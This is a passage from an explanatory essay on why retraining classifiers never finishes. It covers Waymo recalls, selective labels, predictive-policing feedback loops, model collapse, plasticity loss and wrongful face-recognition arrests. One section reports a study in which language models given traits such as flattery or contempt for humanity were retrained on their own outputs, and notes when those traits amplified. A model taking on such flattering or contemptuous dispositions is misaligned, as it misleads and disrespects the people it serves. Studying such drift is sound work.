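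The answer also depends on what counts as a kind of situation. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs Alphabet's driverless taxis, recalled nearly 4,000 of them in June 2026 because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A closed lane is a new kind of situation if the operator counts ramp and lane closures separately, but a familiar one if it counts both as road closures. Finer kinds give a higher estimate, and the right level of detail is the one at which the system's behavior differs.

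### What broad training and testing can prevent

The best objection to the second premise is that a broadly pretrained model may already have most of the distinctions it needs and lack only the names, as Rozumnyi and colleagues' test with the 522 correct labels suggests. If so, an operator can add a label without changing the weights that other labels depend on, which also reduces the side effects in the third premise.

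Pretraining can't supply distinctions that depend on the operator's decisions. If doctors lower the cut-off for hypertension, no earlier collection of readings contains the new rule. No one can list every input missing from the pretraining data, either.

Testing for regressions (things that worked before an update and fail after it) is the natural answer to the third premise. It clearly helps, but least for rare kinds of input. The 5,000 kinds in the Good-Turing example have one input each, so a test can check each kind only once. Small risks also add up over many updates. If each update has a 2% chance of causing a serious regression that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such regression over 50 updates is 64%.

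A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose each round of retraining removes half of a classifier's faults, while new kinds of input bring 10 faults and the update itself causes another 10. If $F_t$ is the number of faults after round $t$, then

$$F_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}F_t + 20$$

and the number settles at 40 wherever it starts. If tests catch eight of the ten faults that each update causes, it settles at 24. If new kinds then become ten times rarer, it settles at 6. Retraining never finishes in any of these cases, but the operator with 6 faults has a much better classifier than the one with 40. The argument is therefore right that operators should budget for maintenance, but it gives no reason to think that maintenance is futile.

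### Labels that exist only for selected cases

A classifier often influences which examples it gets next, contrary to what has been assumed so far. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and a tax office learns whether a return is false only if it audits it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is one form of feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's outputs affect the data it is next trained on.

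Suppose class B in the two-class example is the people who would repay a loan, and the lender approves everyone with x above 0. Of 20,000 applicants, it approves 10,000, of whom 1,590 default. It rejects the other 10,000, of whom 1,590 would have repaid. The lender's records show every default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. If applicants just below the boundary became much more likely to repay, the records would not change.

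Retraining on these records isn't always harmful. If approval depends only on x, then $p(y \mid x)$ is the same among approved applicants as among all applicants, and the selection is a covariate shift. A model of the right form could learn the relationship above 0 and extend it correctly below. But if loan officers also reject people for reasons missing from the data, approved applicants are less risky than rejected applicants with the same x, and the retrained classifier will underestimate the risk of lending to everyone else.

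The lender can get the missing labels by approving some rejected applicants at random. If it approves 2% of them, or 200 people, about 32 will repay and the other 168 or so will default. By giving each person who repays a weight of 50, the lender can estimate that 1,600 of the rejected applicants would have repaid, give or take about 500. A bank might accept the losses from those defaults, but a hospital could hardly withhold treatment at random to find out who would have recovered without it.

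### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Selective labels do more damage when each decision also makes similar decisions more likely. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. They modeled it as an urn of colored balls, with one color for each of two neighborhoods. Each day the software draws a ball at random, sends an officer to that neighborhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same color.

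Let $p$ be A's share of the $n$ balls, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances that an officer sent to each neighborhood discovers a crime. The software adds a ball for A with probability $p\lambda_A$ and one for B with probability $(1-p)\lambda_B$, so the expected change in A's share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)}{n+1}$$

If A has even slightly more crime, this is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so A's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the software sends every officer to A.

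Suppose the chances are 20% in A and 10% in B, and the urn starts with ten balls of each color. Policing in proportion to crime would send two thirds of the visits to A. Leaving out random variation, A's share reaches two thirds after about 250 visits, then keeps rising, to 75% after 600 visits and 90% after 4,800. A short trial would not reveal the problem, because for the first 250 visits the share moves toward the correct value.

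If the two neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the expected change in the share is zero, but the share still settles at a value that depends on early luck. With one ball of each color at the start, every final share is equally likely, so half the time one neighborhood ends up with more than three quarters of the visits. The difference then looks justified in the records, because most of the recorded crime did occur in that neighborhood.

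Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where the officers are. In the 20% and 10% example, if each neighborhood's residents also reported crimes at the same rate as an officer there would discover them, A's share would settle at 73% instead of 100%, which is still above the correct 67%. Ensign and colleagues also found that reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it.

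Their correction ignores some discoveries. When an officer finds a crime in A, the software adds a ball only with a probability equal to B's share of the urn. For a crime found in B, the probability is A's share. The chance of adding a ball is then $p(1-p)\lambda_A$ for A and $p(1-p)\lambda_B$ for B. These chances are always proportional to the crime rates, so A's share settles at two thirds. This is importance weighting again, since a discovery counts for less where the software sends officers more often.

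The urn model is a simplification in which officers don't deter crime, residents don't move, and nobody overrules the software. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation which found that PredPol, a commercial system, disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods and largely avoided white ones. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so would crime records that were biased before anyone installed the software, so the pattern alone isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

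### Five places where a loop can form

Feedback loops in policing and lending both affect the model through its training set. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five types of feedback loop by what a decision changes. The lending examples here are simplified.

| Loop | What a decision changes | Example in lending |
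|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system next | People stop applying to a lender that rejects most of their neighbors |
| Individual | The person's actual situation | A loan pays for training that raises the borrower's income |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A default lowers a credit score long after the borrower's finances recover |
| Outcome | The result the model is predicting | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
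| Model | Which labeled cases the next model learns from | Only approved applicants have a repayment record |

The two loops need different remedies. Approving some rejected applicants at random addresses the model loop but not the outcome loop. Suppose a group of borrowers would default 10% of the time at the normal interest rate and 20% at a higher one. A lender that predicts 20% and charges them the higher rate will find its prediction perfectly calibrated, and more data collected in the same way will only confirm it. To discover that these borrowers would default less often at the normal rate, the lender has to offer that rate to some of them.

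Pagan and colleagues also find that feedback loops can either reduce or reinforce a bias. In the table's loan example, a loan that raises a borrower's income makes their next application stronger, which could narrow a gap between groups.

### Training on a model's own outputs

In the most direct feedback loop, a model produces its own training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that generative models can lose the rare parts of the original distribution this way, which they call model collapse. Part of the cause is sampling. If a kind of input makes up 1% of a model's outputs and the next model trains on 100 of those outputs, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none. The next model can't produce that kind, and neither can any later one. Larger samples only slow the loss.

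Model collapse happens only if each generation's data replace the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added each generation's outputs to it. They proved that, for linear regression, the error then stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow, but grows steadily if the data are replaced. Their experiments with language and image models gave consistent results. Keeping the real examples therefore removes the main cause of collapse.

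When a classifier trains on its own labels, the problem is instead that its confidence can rise while its error rate stays the same. In the two-class example, suppose the operator collects new inputs, lets the classifier label them and trains the next version on the result. The classifier labels every input above 0 as B and every input below 0 as A, so the boundary stays at 0. A misplaced boundary would also stay where it was. But the new training set has no overlap between the classes, because the classifier never gave the same x two different labels. Training can then push confidence toward 100% almost everywhere, which ruins the calibration because the classifier still mislabels 15.9% of inputs.

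The habits of language models behave similarly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity, and then trained each model on its predecessor's outputs. (An operation is "idempotent" if repeating it has no further effect.) They counted a trait as amplified if its score in any cycle from the fourth on was at least 15 points out of 100 higher than in the first model with the trait.

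When each cycle began again from the original model, amplification was rare, occurring in 12 of 270 trials where the models trained on documents written by their predecessors. A small change in the number of examples could also prevent it. Optimism grew in one model that had started from 24 examples of the trait, but with 26 examples it nearly disappeared by the sixth cycle. With more data, traits usually held steady, in one case for at least 20 cycles. When a trait grew, the text usually got worse, and the most optimistic model ended up repeating lucky emojis.

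Amplification was reliable in one setup, where Roe and colleagues updated the same weights in every cycle and trained the model to prefer its latest answers to the original model's. That is expected, since every cycle rewards moving further from the starting point. The amplification mostly vanished when they restarted from the original weights each time. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, another language model scored the traits, and the experiments tested personas rather than wrong labels. Still, the results are good evidence that training on a model's own outputs doesn't inevitably amplify its faults. They also suggest that an operator worried about drift should restart from a fixed earlier model instead of updating the latest one.

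### Losing the ability to learn

Another reason to restart is that a network can become worse at learning anything new after very many updates. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, as distinct from forgetting, which is the loss of old knowledge.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to separate two ImageNet classes, such as two kinds of animal. They reset the last-layer weights for each task and tested only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower the score. Training on earlier tasks made the networks worse at learning later ones. Well-tuned networks reached up to 89% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task accuracy had fallen to about 77%, roughly the level of a linear classifier with no hidden layers.

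One cause is that some units stop responding. If training pushes a ReLU's weights so far that it outputs zero for every example, the slope of the loss with respect to those weights is also zero, and further training can't revive the unit. Dohare and colleagues found that such dead units accumulated over the sequence. The weights also grew larger, which makes learning less stable, and the remaining units became more alike. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a very small share of the least useful units to random starting weights. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks.

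Few operators will make 2,000 such updates, but a second experiment is closer to ordinary practice. The researchers first trained a network on five CIFAR-100 classes, then added five more at a time, keeping all the old examples in the training set. At first, continuing from the existing weights worked better than training from scratch. By the time all 100 classes were present, the continually updated network was about five percentage points less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same data.

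Later work suggests that plasticity loss is manageable. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found several independent causes, so fixing only one was not reliable. But combining two common techniques, layer normalization (which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale) and weight decay (which keeps the weights small), prevented most of the loss in a range of tests.

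Large language models may have a related weakness. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction training than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change, which is a different mechanism from dead units. The effect is small and was found in a small model, but it goes against the idea that more pretraining always makes later updates easier.

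### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Repeated fixes are hard to study from outside because companies rarely publish what they changed or what went wrong afterwards. Waymo's trouble with school buses is an exception, since two federal agencies and a school district kept their own records. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo's taxis were then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already occurred.

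In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The taxis already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. After the update, the software sometimes treated a taxi that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the taxi drove on. This is a regression of the kind the third premise describes, in which changing one part of a system disrupts a behavior that used to work. The software doesn't seem to have mislabeled the bus, because the taxi was already yielding to it when the mistake occurred.

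Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed the change made its taxis better than human drivers in these situations. On 10 December, Waymo filed a formal recall for the 3,067 vehicles it had already updated. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

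Austin's school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, counted five more violations in the two weeks after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the fix had failed, since some of the taxis may not have received it yet. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two Waymo cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transportation director as saying that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24. The same cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, but we can't compare the two rates without knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus.

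FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports Waymo's statement that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" and had seen material improvement. More examples of flashing lights would help if the taxis' software was misreading the lights, but would do little if it read them correctly and then classified the taxi as being in the way.

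A later incident had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children in Austin on 12 January 2026. After three other cars passed the bus, the taxi sent a question to the assistant, who was in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. The software had passed an uncertain case to a person, as a cautious classifier should. Retraining on more pictures of buses wouldn't have corrected the assistant's answer, though it might have let the software identify the bus without help.

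Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Waymo refused the district's request to suspend service near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

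That shows the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix. If the count covers most of the following year, more than four fifths of the incidents would have come after the fix even at an unchanged rate, so the rate could have fallen even though most incidents came later. Calculating the rate requires the number of encounters, which NHTSA had asked for in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with an account of how Waymo detects and classifies stopped buses. The total number of incidents remains confidential.

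The cause of the later incidents has also not been established, nor has any role for misclassification. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has greatly improved its taxis' behavior around school buses and has received no citations since March. Those months include the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it. But Austin's cameras had caught Waymo's taxis repeatedly the previous autumn, so if the statement is accurate, the later changes probably worked better than the first fix.

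## When the thing mislabelled is a person

Suppose police scan a million faces in search of 100 people. Their software flags 90% of the people they want and 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 90 correct flags and about 1,000 mistaken ones, so only 8% of the flags are right. In general,

$$P(\text{sought} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate (1 in 10,000 here), $h$ is the share of sought people whom the software flags, and $f$ is the false positive rate. The software sorts 99.9% of the million people correctly, and a seller could truthfully advertise that figure. An officer who took it for the chance that a flagged person is the right one would be off by a factor of twelve.

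A false positive rate ten times lower would raise the share of flags that are correct to 47%. If police were then looking for only ten people, the share would fall back to 8%.

Some real systems do better than the example. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the live face recognition that police in London and South Wales use. At the recommended setting, with 10,000 people on the list, the system recognized 89% of the listed people who walked past and wrongly flagged 0.017% of everyone else. In the crowd of a million, it would correctly flag 89 people and wrongly flag 170. Whether this is acceptable depends on what police do next, since arresting 170 innocent people would be far worse than checking their names.

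### How a face search works

Live scanning compares many passers-by with a short list, but detectives more often compare one picture of an unknown person with a huge collection of stored photographs. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, describes the steps in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) on behalf of Robert Dillon, whom police in Florida arrested after such a search. The software finds the face in the picture and turns it into a list of numbers called a template, much like one of CLIP's embeddings. It then scores how similar this template is to that of each stored photograph and returns the highest-scoring people as candidates.

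The search always ranks someone highest, even when the person in the picture is missing from the collection. Every candidate is then wrong, but the ranking looks the same as it would otherwise. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has the same problem with an airplane, except that here there are millions of labels instead of two. An operator can set a minimum score, below which the search returns nobody, but that only helps if pictures of people outside the collection rarely score above it.

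Searches return more strangers as the collection grows. Suppose two photographs of different people have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the minimum. A search of $N$ photographs would then return about $N/10^6$ strangers. FACES, a system that Florida police share, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, which would give about 38 strangers per search. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that Clearview AI, a company that collects photographs from websites and social media, has more than 60 billion images, which would give more than 60,000. Developers can raise the minimum for larger collections, but the search will then miss more people whose pictures are poor. A larger collection is more likely to include the right person, but it also contains strangers who look more like that person.

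The similarity score is not the probability that a candidate is the right person. A score of 93% might be common among strangers in one program and rare in another. To turn the score into a probability, someone would have to measure how often candidates with that score were the right person, using pictures of similar quality and a similar collection.

The accuracy of face recognition depends heavily on picture quality. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested searches of 26.6 million photographs in 2018, the most accurate program missed the right person about 0.2% of the time. The photographs were mostly police portraits, taken from the front in good light. A frame from a security camera may show a small face in shadow, turned to one side. Matching it against portraits involves a covariate shift, so the 0.2% figure does not apply.

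### Error rates by demographic group

An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. The best-known early evidence came from a different task, labeling faces male or female. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that did this. Error rates reached 34.7% on women with darker skin but never exceeded 0.8% on men with lighter skin. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions in *Actionable Auditing*. Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Microsoft had broadened its training data but also changed the classifier, so the data alone may not explain its improvement.

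NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the main reference on face matching, tested 189 programs on over 18 million images. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. The rates were typically highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several programs developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, though NIST did not test the cause. Some of the most accurate search programs had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

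Six years later, Britain had a system with gaps as large as those NIST had found. The National Physical Laboratory tested the program that police used to search the Police National Database, and the Home Office, the interior ministry, published the results in December 2025. The middle column gives the share of searches that returned a candidate even though the person was not in the database. The last column is a calculation that assumes the right person is in the database in one in ten searches and that the program finds 90% of those people in every group.

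| Person in the picture | False positive rate | Candidates who would be the right person |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 99.6% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 71% |
| Black | 5.5% | 65% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 96% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 50% |

Under these assumptions, a detective could rely on nearly every candidate for a white suspect but on only half of those for a Black woman. These rates apply at one minimum score, and a higher minimum narrowed the gap. According to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (The Guardian, 2025), police chiefs ordered a higher minimum but withdrew the order after forces complained. The higher minimum had reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Much of the remaining gap therefore resulted from how people who knew about it chose to use the program.

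The Home Office has since bought another program, for which it reported no statistically significant bias. This is encouraging, but false positives are so rare that a test could miss a real difference between groups. At the live system's rate of 0.017%, a test with 10,000 people from each group would produce about two mistakes per group. If one group's true rate were twice as high, it would produce three or four, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

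More varied training data narrows the gaps but doesn't close them. In *Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition Using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Deng (2020) found that networks trained on equal numbers of people from four racial groups still did best on white faces. Even if error rates were equal, a group that police searched for twice as often as another would get twice as many false matches. The resulting arrests can enter the records used for predictive policing.

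### Angela Lipps

In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps outside her home in Tennessee because police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud. She had never been to North Dakota. She spent six months in jail, according to the complaint in her $10 million lawsuit, which is summarized in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges at Christmas, after she and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. By then she had lost her home, her car and other belongings.

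The software played a small part. A woman had used a fake ID at several banks, and an investigator in neighboring West Fargo used Clearview to search for the face on the ID. The search led to a photograph of Lipps on social media. PPC Land quotes Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, as saying it had "identified a potential suspect with similar features". A face search finds similar features. Even a correct match would have shown only whose picture was on the ID, and people who use fake IDs may well put someone else's picture on them.

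A Fargo detective then requested the arrest warrant. Lipps alleges that the detective ignored evidence that she lived in Tennessee, and that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the banks' security footage. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) reproduces the police department's timeline, which covers the 162 days from Lipps's arrest on 14 July to her release on 23 December. The first interview in the timeline was on 19 December.

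Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that Fargo's lawyers deny all her allegations and have asked the court to dismiss the case for good. The city could make several arguments. Its police did not run the search, and Zibolski said they took further investigative steps without AI. He also pointed out that a prosecutor found probable cause (the US standard of evidence for an arrest) and that a judge agreed and authorized her transfer to North Dakota. She spent the first 108 days in Tennessee, partly because of alleged probation violations in an older, unrelated case. FindLaw attributes the delay to her attempt to contest the transfer and notes that the number of agencies involved makes it harder to hold any one of them responsible.

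The city's argument about the length of her detention seems fair. Its argument about probable cause is weaker, because the prosecutor and the judge relied on what the detective sent them. If his file left out the reasons for doubt, their approval is weak evidence of probable cause.

In Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), Zibolski acknowledged that officers had overlooked steps and described a new process in which a supervisor could ask for more work before a case goes to prosecutors. He said his department first learned on 5 December that Lipps was in custody. But Kramer, in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*, describes an email notifying six Fargo detectives of her arrest in July.

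### The Jacksonville arrests

Robert Dillon's case shows in more detail how police can turn a search result into an apparent identification. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a young girl to leave with him. Dillon, a crab fisherman, lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never visited the city. The account below comes mainly from his lawyers' filings, and the court has not ruled on their allegations.

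An officer photographed a screen playing the restaurant's security footage. The man's face was blurry, turned to one side and partly in shadow. A patrol officer at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and emailed the result, "Similarity: 93%", without a warning that it was only a lead. Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, reports that three days later an analyst in the same office tried the picture in several other face recognition programs, "with negative results". According to a new filing, nobody passed those results on to the investigators in Jacksonville Beach.

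Leaving out the negative results made the match look much stronger than it was. If each of five programs independently has a 10% chance of returning a stranger who looks like a convincing match, the chance that at least one does is 41%. One match in five searches is then weak evidence, but an investigator who hears only about the match can't know that.

Police next showed the restaurant's manager a lineup of Dillon's photograph and five others, and she said she was 100% sure that Dillon was the man in the footage. The ACLU argues that such a lineup repeats the software's mistake. The search had picked Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage, and police then chose the other five because they looked like Dillon, so he was likely to resemble the real culprit most.

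Suppose a witness picks the guilty person 60% of the time and a randomly chosen innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, which would raise a probability of 8% to 34%. If the suspect is a look-alike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the probability rises from 8% to 9%. The lineup still has a little value, since a witness may remember something that the picture doesn't show. But the warrant application presented the manager's choice as if it were independent confirmation of the software's result.

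The investigator also had evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the man. The manager had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lives 300 miles away. Dillon had told the investigator by phone that he has a scar running from his hairline to his nose. License plate readers in the county had no record of Dillon's truck or motorcycle around the date of the incident, though he could have traveled another way. According to the complaint, the warrant application mentioned none of this.

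Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later. The Jacksonville Beach police responded that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to go ahead with any warrant request. The city opposes the new filing, and as of early December 2026 the court had not decided whether to accept it.

The same sheriff's office arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, for car theft after another false match. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man, referred to as Nick, whose arrest cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter.

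In July 2026 the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches. In more than half, a witness had picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. We can't calculate an error rate from this count, because nobody knows how many searches police have run or how many wrongful arrests never became public. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), in the case of a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, quotes a former Detroit police chief as saying that the technology used alone would misidentify people "96 percent of the time". That was an informal estimate of one city's older system, but such a figure is plausible where the right person is often missing from the collection.

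### The Kentucky ruling

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A detective ran a picture from the bank's camera through face recognition software and identified him as Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police jailed Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) adds that the software had returned two different men, and that the lawsuit does not explain why the detective chose Osorio. If the software did return two men, the output alone was enough to show that at least one match was wrong.

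Osorio sued the detective, who denied wrongdoing and argued that he had not violated any clearly established law. In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his view that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights.

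The court has not found that the detective did what Osorio alleges, because at this stage a judge asks whether the plaintiff's account, if true, would justify a lawsuit. A trial court's decision also does not bind other courts. Even so, the judge placed the fault in how the detective used the result. He saw good reason to think that the warrant would have been refused if the detective had fully explained how he reached his conclusion.

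An Ohio case is harder because the match may have been right. Cleveland police used Clearview to identify a murder suspect, then searched his home and found evidence against him. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the trial judge compared the match to an anonymous tip, which is not enough for a search warrant, and excluded the evidence. According to ACLU of Ohio, which supported the ruling, police had not told the judge who issued the warrant about the face search. Prosecutors appealed. Requiring corroboration can thus keep police from using a true lead as well as a false one, although here they could have looked for other evidence before applying for the warrant.

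### Four other systems

A person can be harmed when software puts them in the wrong category. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then switched between labeling her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

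The car would have had enough time to stop if the software had acted on her movement across the road, regardless of how it labelled her. The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a delay that Uber had added to prevent false alarms held back the braking for one second. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the Board named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

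On 20 October 2025, a weapon detector made by Omnilert flagged a student's bag of chips as a possible gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff reviewed the image and canceled the alert. The principal had not noticed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help. Armed officers arrived and handcuffed the 16-year-old student at gunpoint. Omnilert maintained that its system had worked as intended because it had sent the image to people for review. The system did do that, but a review is of little use if the people who can send armed officers don't learn its result.

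In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos had labeled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologized and stopped the program from using the word. *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (Simonite, 2018), in Wired, found that searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" still returned nothing, and reporters at The New York Times got similar results in 2023. Removing a label prevents the program from applying it wrongly, but also from applying it to real gorillas. Google judged that finding apes was not worth the risk of another such insult. This was a sensible temporary repair, but it did not fix the cause of the error, and it would not work for a label that people need.

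The Israeli army reportedly used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that a check of a sample had found it right in about 90% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. One source said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

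Another source, who had worked with the team that trained the system, said that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers among the examples. If this is accurate, a test against the same labels would count the system as correct when it marked a civil defense worker, so the 90% figure could be too high. More examples labelled the same way would only teach the system the wider definition more precisely.

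The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either account against the training data or the target files. The sources' statements are serious evidence because they are detailed and partly agree with one another, but they do not establish how often the system's output led to a death.

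### Corroboration and human review

Police policies in many places already require officers to corroborate a face match. A policy text from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) includes the principle that a match "does not by itself establish probable cause". Officers in Florence were supposed to treat a match only as a lead, and Jacksonville Beach had a similar rule, but the arrests in both places happened anyway. According to the ACLU, the Jacksonville Beach rule left open what other evidence officers needed, how they should build a lineup around a match and what they had to tell a judge.

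A better rule would specify evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance, such as phone location, payment records or a verified link to the place of the crime. Detroit and Indiana come close, as they forbid an arrest based only on a face match followed by a photo lineup. Such a rule would have blocked the case against Dillon as his lawyers describe it. It might not have helped Lipps, since Fargo's police chief said his officers had taken other steps. A weak extra step could satisfy a loosely written rule.

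The Fargo Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, requires officers to document why they need a search. It also calls for them to submit every available picture of the unknown person, partly to obtain a "broader pool of potential suspects". More pictures can help if officers look for a candidate who matches all of them. But if officers follow up anyone who matches a single picture, the extra pictures will mostly add innocent people to the pool.

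Human review is a limited safeguard against misidentification, because matching unfamiliar faces is hard. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to check candidate lists from a passport system. Passport officers who used face recognition software in their jobs were wrong about half the time, no better than untrained students. Specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better, but were still wrong in roughly three cases out of ten.

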